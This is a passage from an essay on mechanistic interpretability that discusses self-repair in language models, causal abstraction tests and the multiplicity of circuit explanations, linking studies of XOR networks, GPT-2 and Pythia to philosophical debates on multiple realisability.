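McGrath and colleagues studied this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each layer, they measured the *direct effect*, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They also measured the *total effect*, which is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond.

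For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. Suppose a layer adds 3 points directly to the score for "baseball", but ablating it lowers the score by only 1 point. Later layers must then have made up the other 2 points.

McGrath and colleagues called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The developers had trained this model without *dropout*, which would usually explain such robustness. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

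The effect differs from recovery after a brain injury because a patient's brain reorganises over months, whereas the network compensates during the same computation. Ablation does not change the weights, so they already allowed whatever layer 20 does afterwards.

Compensation shows that another route is available, but not that the undamaged network uses it. The undamaged network may still rely on a single mechanism to recall that Wagner played baseball.

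The replacement activations weaken the inference further. McGrath and colleagues replaced the ablated layer's output with its output from other prompts, so the later layers received activations mostly from one text and partly from another. Perhaps no actual text would produce this mixture. To show that the network uses the second route in normal operation, researchers would have to find unaltered prompts for which layer 18 contributes little to the output and layer 20 contributes most.

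Some of what looks like repair may not involve another route. McGrath and colleagues noticed that some MLP blocks normally push the score of the preferred answer down, and do so less after an ablation has reduced that score. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in unaltered models. They compared the contributions of neighbouring layers using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. In five of the seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo a little of what the previous one added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. The number of corrections per token rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context.

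Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer corrects the previous layer's contribution more strongly when that contribution is larger. This could make a network seem to repair itself when it doesn't. Suppose one layer adds 5 points to the right answer's score and the next layer normally removes 1. If we ablate the first layer, the next layer has nothing to correct, so the score falls by 4 points instead of 5. The loss is smaller than the direct effect, but no other component has taken over the first layer's function.

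This doesn't explain why layer 20 contributed more than before, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test the Chinchilla model. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in the IOI circuit. So self-repair seems to involve at least two processes, only one of which involves a component increasing its contribution.

Self-repair may still matter for variation over time. Tigges and colleagues think it could help keep performance steady when a head loses its role during training, though they did not test this. A backup route that an undamaged network never uses could become the main route after further training.

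### What fixed weights guarantee

If a researcher correctly traces how a model completes one text, every copy of the model will complete that text in the same way until someone changes the weights. A neuroscientist cannot assume this kind of repeatability in a patient. But fixed weights do not guarantee that the model will use the same mechanism on another prompt, even if that prompt poses the same problem and has the same answer.

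Kim's formula can allow for this with a condition about the prompt:

When a network with weights W receives a prompt of type T, it is doing M if and only if it is in P.

The condition has content because we can tell, without looking inside the network, whether a prompt mentions the recipient first or second. If the two groups in GPT-2 small are real, two such laws might cover all the wordings that Franco and colleagues tried.

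The approach becomes less useful as the number of types grows. Pythia-160M would need many more types, though their laws might differ only in small details. In Gemma-2 2B, neither the order of the names nor the wording cleanly separates the circuits, so a researcher might have to keep narrowing T until it described only a few prompts. Endicott's objection about Sally's brain would then apply to Kim's laws. They might all be true, but we could learn very little from each about the next prompt.

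## Whether the evidence can single out one mechanism

Suppose a network uses a single mechanism for one type of prompt, and a researcher wants to identify it. If several incompatible explanations pass all her tests, she can't tell which is correct, and she can't infer how many mechanisms the network has from the number of explanations that pass.

### Two ways to look for a mechanism

A full explanation of a network's behaviour covers both the algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step happens. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two research strategies by which of these the researcher looks for first.

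In the *where-then-what* strategy, she begins by looking for a circuit that behaves like the whole network. She can measure its success by its *circuit error*:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree ÷ all inputs tested)

A circuit that agrees with the network on nine inputs out of ten has an error of 0.1, and a perfect circuit has an error of 0. She then interprets the circuit by deciding what each neuron's activations stand for. Her interpretation has to be *consistent*. For example, if she reads a neuron as an "and" gate, its activation must fall in the range she reads as 1 when she reads both inputs as 1, and in the range she reads as 0 otherwise.

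In the *what-then-where* strategy, a researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, such as one of the two formulas for XOR, and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test the candidate, she makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network and checks whether both respond the same way.

### Intervening on a network and an algorithm together

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this kind of test with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Here is a natural algorithm for the task:

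1. Check whether the objects in the first pair match.
2. Check whether the objects in the second pair match.
3. Answer "yes" if the two checks gave the same result, and "no" otherwise.

A small network, simplified from one of theirs, has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. Hidden unit h1 outputs x1 − x2 and h2 outputs x2 − x1, but each outputs 0 if its difference is negative. Units h3 and h4 do the same for x3 and x4. The network outputs "yes" when h1 + h2 equals h3 + h4. A researcher proposes that h1 and h2 together hold the result of step 1, and that this result is "match" when h1 equals h2.

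She tests this with an *interchange intervention*, which is patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. She runs both on a *base* input and a *source* input. Then she runs both on the base input again, but replaces the result of step 1 with its value from the source:

| Run | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Network's answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
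| Base: 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | **no** | differ | match | **no** |
| Source: 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | **no** | match | differ | **no** |
| Base, with step 1 from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **yes** | match | match | **yes** |

Neither input gets the answer "yes" normally, but the intervention changes both answers to "yes", so the proposal passes. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such tests that a proposal passes:

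accuracy = (base–source pairs for which network and algorithm agree after the intervention) ÷ (all base–source pairs)

The 16 possible inputs make 256 pairs, and under the researcher's proposal the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. If the researcher had proposed that h1 alone holds the result of step 1, they would have agreed on only 168 pairs, an accuracy of about 66%.

The formal idea behind the test is *causal abstraction*. Let N be the network, A the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. We need a map τ that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The requirement is that

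τ(Run(N with i)) = Run(A with ω(i))

for every intervention i in some agreed set, where "Run" means the values of all the variables once the system has finished. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. In the last row of the table, i sets h1 and h2 to 0, ω(i) sets step 1 to "match", and both sides end in "yes".

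Interchange accuracy is a weaker standard than full causal abstraction. It compares only final answers and, as Méloux and colleagues point out, lets a researcher ignore parts of the network that her explanation leaves out.

### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network is small enough for them to check every possible circuit, which nobody can do for a language model.

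The researchers found 85 circuits with zero error, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the what-then-where strategy, they tested only two candidate algorithms. Both fitted the network with 100% interchange accuracy, in 159 different ways even after the researchers excluded mappings that were narrower versions of others. So the usual standards don't determine which algorithm the network uses or where it is located.

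It is sometimes harmless for a circuit to have more than one interpretation. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit trivially counts as an interpretation of itself, and we can get others by describing it in more or less detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by counting only explanations in which logic gates correspond to particular neurons.

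Even so, the thousands of interpretations mostly describe the same events in different ways, because the weights and activations are the same under every interpretation. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In half of them, a certain neuron means "not both inputs are on", and in the other half it means "neither input is on". The meaning depends on whether the researcher sets the boundary between 0 and 1 at an activation of −0.003 or 0.321. The toy unit that computes 2A + B allowed two interpretations for the same reason.

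Other interpretations on the list hardly differ. For example, one is the exclusion formula, and the next is the same formula with a redundant step. Counting these as one explanation would give a smaller total, but still more than one.

It is harder to say whether the 85 circuits are separate mechanisms. Each can compute XOR by itself once the rest of the network is removed, and that is true however the network is described. But a network with six hidden neurons is too small for 85 separate circuits, so they must overlap heavily, and adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. All of them run at once in the intact network, so they would be separate mechanisms only if different inputs relied on different circuits, as prompts with different name orders seem to in GPT-2 small.

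### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks, varying the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five. The median number of explanations rose steeply:

| Strategy | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what: interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| What-then-where: perfect minimal mappings | 8 | 3,700 |

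These medians leave out the networks for which the researchers found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are too low, because the researchers skipped every circuit that included more than about 70% of the network.

Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates the network learned rose from one to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each task. There was no significant change between four and six gates. Language models learn far more tasks but are also far larger, so we can't tell from these results which effect would be stronger in them.

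To test more realistic data, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could exhaustively search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

All of these networks are tiny or very simple compared with a transformer, and they have no attention heads. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why. This seems right, since researchers apply the same standards to large language models as to these small networks.

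### Which neurons does an answer depend on?

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used a more limited method to study real language models. He was responding to a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B had to answer a riddle about *The Lion King*. The correct answer was Scar, but when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the group matters, but removing a smaller group or a completely different one might have had the same effect.

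Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons because each has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. He tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. For each question Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), saved the activations of the 12 neurons, and patched them into the run on the full question.

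Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Changing the preference rarely required all 12. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the preference alone. Such pairs seemed to be more common when the model was less confident, which he measured as the correct answer's score minus the intermediate answer's score. He found them in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was less than 4 points, but in only 4 of the other 13. He calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

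Two separate subsets of neurons that can each overturn an answer may reflect simple addition rather than two mechanisms. Suppose that patching any one of four neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 2 points, and that these effects add up. If the lead is 3 points, any two of the neurons can overturn the answer, so the four split into two pairs that each succeed. If the lead is 7 points, all four are needed, even though each neuron does the same thing as before. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, which supports this explanation. Showing that a group of neurons can overturn an answer also doesn't show that the group could produce it.

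Yavuz's earlier experiment on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B shows how much the result can depend on the method of ablation. The model answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But when Yavuz instead gave the same 12 neurons their values from other capital-city questions, the lead hardly changed.

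The two methods give different results because these neurons behave almost identically on every question. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. The model depends on this roughly constant signal, so setting the neurons to zero does damage, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. Someone who used only zero ablation might have concluded that they store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The two methods measure different things, so their different results here don't reveal two mechanisms. Only replacing the activations with values from other questions tests whether the neurons carry information specific to one question.

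Yavuz's study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and he intervened only at the last position of the prompt. His results also depend on which 12 neurons he selected, so two subsets that overlap within that group may have alternatives outside it.

### Dormant pathways

A variable in an algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. Many researchers think networks store information in *directions*, meaning fixed combinations of many activations. *Distributed alignment search* uses training to find a direction that passes interchange tests. The researcher then patches only the part of the activations that lies along that direction.

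Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warn that such a patch can work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They give a toy network that copies a number x from its input to its output. It has three hidden units, and its output is 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3:

- H1 always equals x, but the output ignores it.
- H2 is always 0, although it would affect the output if it ever changed.
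- H3 always equals x and does all the work.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are 1, 0 and 1, and with an input of 5 they are 5, 0 and 5. Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along the direction that combines H1 and H2 equally. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from H1, but the patch splits it equally, adding 2 to both H1 and H2. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, as it would if the direction carried x to the output, even though the direction combines a unit that is *disconnected* from the output (H1) with one that is *dormant* (H2) and leaves out H3, the only unit that does carry x to the output.

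Makelov and colleagues think the same thing happens in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the indirect object task. Earlier work had attributed this information to attention heads, but they found a direction in the MLP block of layer 8 that seemed to carry it. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. The figure dropped to 13.5% when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP block didn't reduce the preference at all. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, which suggests that the model uses that direction.

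Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such findings as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. Their best argument is that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. In the toy network, H3 is clearly the right answer. But part of H3's direction has no effect on the output, because raising H3 by 2 and lowering H2 by 1 leaves the output the same. If we remove that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify H3 itself as an illusion.

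Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 small weak. The direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they take to mean that the search found nothing. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction will fit its own pair and probably no others.

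These objections succeed against the test and make the evidence from real models less convincing. But they don't remove the problem in the toy network, where an intervention has exactly the intended effect and still leads to the wrong account of how the network copies a number. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper.) Wu and colleagues say that clear examples in real models would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The warning would still hold, because a route that works only while someone is intervening, as with self-repair after ablation, doesn't give the undisturbed network a second mechanism.

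### Freer translations

Distributed alignment search usually allows only linear translations of the activations, such as rotations. If we allow any reversible translation, we can attribute steps to a system that it never takes separately. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the two-pairs task that checks whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. It never checks the second pair on its own, but we can deduce the result of that check from the first check and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. A suitable translation therefore makes the three-step algorithm a causal abstraction of this circuit.

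Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If there is no limit on how complicated the translation may be, *any* algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of *any* network that meets five assumptions:

1. We could in principle list all the possible inputs, as we can with texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
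3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers interchange interventions and combinations of them, which are what researchers use in practice. Roughly, it holds because each layer's activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can recover any value that the algorithm would have computed from that input. After an intervention, the translation can also select activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The translation then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

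Sutter and colleagues also trained a separate neural network to perform such translations. On the two-pairs task, non-linear translations fitted the three-step algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer. Linear translations fitted it noticeably worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which on its own could look like evidence of where the network carries out the algorithm.

On the indirect object task, researchers tested Pythia models against an algorithm that works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Non-linear translations achieved 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. These models had not learned the task and had no mechanism for it, so the perfect score shows only that a description fits.

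The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable amount of data or that it will work on new inputs. On the two-pairs task, an algorithm that first copies one object and then computes the answer in a single step never scored much above 50%, whatever kind of translation Sutter and colleagues used. They suspect their translator was too small.

Allowing only linear translations would avoid the problem, since these came close to a perfect fit on the indirect object task only once the model had finished training. But we would then need a reason to think that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, and Csordás and colleagues found a clear example in small recurrent networks in 2024. Geiger and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found a non-linear example of a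 causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak support for the restriction, because most researchers have looked only for linear examples. We may miss real mechanisms with the restriction but can find any mechanism we like without it, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

### Putnam's triviality argument

Putnam had raised a similar worry about minds in 1988. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system realises every automaton with a finite number of states. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) explains his reasoning with a system that passes through eight physical states, S0 to S7, one per minute. If we label the even-numbered states 1 and the odd-numbered states 0, the system produces the sequence 10101010. If we label the first four states 1 and the last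 four 0, it produces 11110000. The physical process is the same in both cases, and nothing in the system favours either labelling. John Searle illustrated the point by suggesting that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

Here one physical process realises many computations, which is the reverse of multiple realisability. This is a problem for functionalism, because if having a mind means running the right computation, and everything runs every computation, then walls have minds.

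Many philosophers replied that a list of labels is not enough. David Chalmers, for example, required each part of the computation to correspond to a part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between them. A system would then have to pass through the right number of states and also respond correctly if one of its parts had been in a different state.

Interchange interventions test for causal relations of this kind, but that does not by itself rule out trivial cases. Geiger and colleagues observe that Sutter and colleagues have in effect given a stronger version of Putnam's argument, which succeeds even with a causal requirement. This version is narrower in one respect, because it covers only networks that already solve the task, not objects such as walls. Hemmo and Shenker add that some fairly simple systems run more than one computation at a time, even under the stricter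 definitions of computation.

Geiger and colleagues think we should test an explanation by what it predicts about new cases. Suppose a child has learned the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she uses the three-step algorithm, she should also succeed with arrows, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". An explanation that only fits her past answers gives no prediction about arrows. Similarly, a contrived translation between an algorithm and a network may fit every prompt a researcher has tried and fail on the next one. Some evidence suggests that more natural translations do better. Huang and colleagues (2025) used linear methods to locate variables in language models, and these variables helped predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

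New cases help decide between rival explanations only when the explanations predict different results. The two XOR formulas, for example, give the same output for every input, so a researcher has to intervene inside the network to look for evidence that favours one. What she finds will depend on which translations she allows between the network's internal states and the formulas' variables.

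## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

GPT-2 small seems to use one group of circuits when the recipient's name comes first and another when it comes second. We can't say whether these are two mechanisms or two versions of one until we know what two circuits must have in common to be the same mechanism. Researchers rely on at least four criteria:

- On the *component criterion*, two circuits are the same if they consist of the same parts and connections.
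- On the *transfer criterion*, they are the same if each can do the other's job, so that a circuit found with one set of prompts works equally well on another set.
- On the *intervention criterion*, they are the same if they hold the same intermediate values, so that moving a value from one run to another has the expected effect.
- On the *algorithm criterion*, they are the same if they follow the same steps, wherever in the network those steps happen.

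These criteria can give different answers. Suppose two chips use the exclusion formula for XOR, but one has its gates on the left and the other has them on the right. The chips differ in their components but match on the other three criteria. A chip that uses the two-case formula would match them only on the transfer criterion.

Comparing circuits by their components can make one mechanism look like several. It can also hide a difference between mechanisms, because the same attention head may carry different signals on different prompts, as the name-mover head does in GPT-2 small. Comparing circuits by their performance can also make different mechanisms look the same.

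### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether language models use different mechanisms for common and rare words. They used a copying task in which the meaning of the words doesn't matter. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It should then output the target word.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth, control condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. With five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions and three word samples per condition, they obtained 75 circuits.

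They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that patches a network's connections one at a time. The patches use signals from a corrupted prompt in which random words replace the repeated five. If patching a connection hardly changes the model's output, ACDC deletes it. On average, 31% of the connections remained in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the models above 70 million parameters, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place reduced accuracy to almost zero.

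On the component criterion, the bands seem to have different mechanisms, but most of the variation between circuits has nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of the connections found in either, while two circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, shared 38.5%. The difference between same-band and different-band overlap is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is never more than 3.2 percentage points.

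Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the variation arises because networks contain redundant connections. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can delete one but must then keep the other, and a tiny difference between samples may determine which one it keeps.

### Do the circuits transfer?

To apply the transfer criterion, the researchers started with the *universal core*, the connections that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the connections found in only one band's circuit and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

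transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other bands ÷ improvement on the circuit's own band

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the circuit's own band and by 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%. If these connections performed a computation that only one band needed, they should have helped the other bands much less.

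Whole circuits did not always transfer so well. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The circuits for rare words are larger and contain many of the same connections as the circuits for common words, which may explain the difference. In a smaller experiment on choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference in transfer reversed in four of the five models.

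By itself, the universal core recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The universal core also contains most of the heads that researchers already associate with copying. Some of these attend to the previous word, and others, known as *induction heads*, find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

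Two results from Bayat Makou and colleagues complicate this account. Adding a single band's connections to the universal core restores all the accuracy the core was missing, yet these connections contribute almost nothing once the connections shared by most bands are present. Both results could be correct if either group of connections can complete the core. The model would then have several routes for the same information, though not a separate one for each band. The researchers consider their results consistent with such redundancy but do not claim to have established it.

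To apply the intervention criterion, they patched the residual stream at the last position of one prompt into a run on another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. However, they patched a late layer in every model, by which point the network may already have worked out the answer. If so, the patch would succeed whatever mechanism had produced the answer. The result is therefore good evidence that the models represent the answer in the same way for common and rare words, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way.

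### Components or connections

The result also depends on what a researcher keeps when running a circuit on its own. Suppose a head sends its output to three later components, and ACDC selects only one of these connections. An *edge-level* test keeps only that connection, whereas a *source-level* test keeps all three because the head belongs to the circuit.

The universal core was 12% to 62% accurate in edge-level tests and 51% to 99% accurate in source-level tests. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. Most of the core's success in source-level tests depends on connections that ACDC did not select for every condition, so a researcher who used only those tests might wrongly conclude that the core is a nearly complete mechanism. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies have used the more permissive source-level test.

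### What the transfer tests could miss

The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. The researchers found a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared when they replaced deleted signals with zeros, and was no longer statistically significant when they replaced them with averages. They take this as a sign that the advantage came from the ablation method. But both replacements did so much damage in the larger models that they might have hidden a real advantage. Whatever its cause, the advantage is far smaller than the improvement of 10 to 73 points that the added connections bring to every band.

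The tests also cannot detect some finer differences. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at all positions in the text at once, so it could miss two frequency bands using the same connection at different positions. The researchers did find one real effect of frequency, whose cause is unknown. The models settle on their prediction 78% to 90% of the way through their layers for rare words, but 61% to 72% of the way through for common ones. This might count as a difference in mechanism if we required the same steps to happen in the same layers.

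### Networks trained to use two rules

If a test finds no separate mechanisms, we need to know whether it would have found them if they existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt was a cue that indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a certain token and answer with the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and look up the answer in a fixed table memorised during training. Prompts that differed only in the cue could have different correct answers.

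Seven of the ten networks learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used ablation to check that the rules depended on different components. Six networks passed because removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the use of the table, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite.

The researchers then applied their usual methods and found separate mechanisms in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, not much more than the 14% expected from their sizes alone. Adding the connections for one rule did not help with the other, and the average transfer efficiency was −6%.

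This control is valuable because it shows that the tests don't classify all circuits as interchangeable. But it is an easy case, because in every network used, one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP blocks. We can't tell whether the tests would distinguish two methods that share most of their components.

The two rules also give different answers to the same question. The networks have fixed weights and two mechanisms, but each performs a different function, whereas Horgan suggested that one mental state might have several realisers in an unchanged brain. A closer test would be to train a network in which copying and the memorised table gave the *same* answer, then see whether researchers could use the methods to tell which one the network had used.

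### Circuits that fail on different prompts

Mahale (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*, having kept the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (indirect object identification) the same while varying the analysis. Two competent analysts might choose different ways to search for a circuit, ablate the rest of the network or measure success, and each could cite published work to defend those choices. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit.

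The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits also conflicted on where GPT-2 small performs the task. It was mainly in the early layers in about 48% of them, in the late layers in 44%, and in the middle in the rest.

It could still be that all these circuits are interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues believe theirs are. To find out, Mahale checked whether they succeeded on the same prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Some of this agreement is coincidence, which *Cohen's kappa* corrects for:

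kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, suppose two circuits are each right on 80% of prompts. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Agreement on 68% of prompts therefore gives a kappa of 0, agreement on 84% gives 0.5, and agreement on all of them gives 1. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which prompts another would get right. Mahale concludes that they are not one mechanism described in different words.

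### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Identifying the recipient |
| What varied | Frequency of the words | Settings of the analysis |
| Typical overlap between circuits | 37% to 76%, depending on the model | 4% |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
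| Main test of interchangeability | Accuracy on other bands | Success on the same prompts, corrected for chance |
| Result | Largely interchangeable | Not interchangeable |

A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and we would not expect a circuit that barely works to match one that works well. But size can't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 for circuits of every size.

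The choice of measure probably matters more. Two circuits can be equally accurate on common and rare words and still fail on different prompts. In the copying study, pairs of circuits in models above 70 million parameters agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, and their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of prompts if both were 88% accurate, and on about 92% if both were 96% accurate. The raw agreement is therefore compatible with a kappa near zero. So the results don't directly conflict, and measuring both sets of circuits with kappa might show that they are more alike than the two conclusions suggest.

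Neither study shows how many mechanisms the models have. An analyst's settings can't change how GPT-2 small completes a prompt. If two of Mahale's circuits fail on different prompts, each may omit a different part of one mechanism, or they may be separate routes that operate at the same time. A low kappa is good evidence that the circuits are not equivalent when each runs on its own, but not that the intact model performs the task in thousands of ways. The copying study makes it unlikely that each frequency band has its own mechanism, but it doesn't rule out redundant routes that serve every band.

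### When two interpretations are equivalent

Even if two circuits agreed on every prompt, they might follow different algorithms, like the two kinds of XOR chip. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, offers a definition of sameness for this case. An *interpretation* is an algorithm stated in terms of particular variables, and an *implementation* is any network it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

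The definition also allows for approximate equivalence. Given some measure of the distance between networks, the difference between two interpretations is the greatest distance from an implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other. Suppose the implementations of one interpretation lie at points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and those of another at 0, 1 and 5. The point furthest from the other set is 5, whose nearest neighbour there is 2, so the interpretations differ by 3. Two interpretations with exactly the same implementations differ by 0.

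Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva devised a test called *congruity*, which doesn't even require knowing what the interpretations are. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then ask whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If both networks have the same interpretation, each should come out closer about half the time:

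congruity = 1 − |2 × (share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer) − 1|

Congruity is 1 if a network's own variant is closer half the time, 0.5 if it is closer three quarters of the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates without sorting. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting algorithms, so the test also detected similarity between algorithms that share a step.

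Sun and Toneva also applied their test to indirect object identification. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why. Uncertainty about circuits also affects the test, because someone has to decide which components are outside a circuit before creating the variants.

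### Why sameness depends on a level of description

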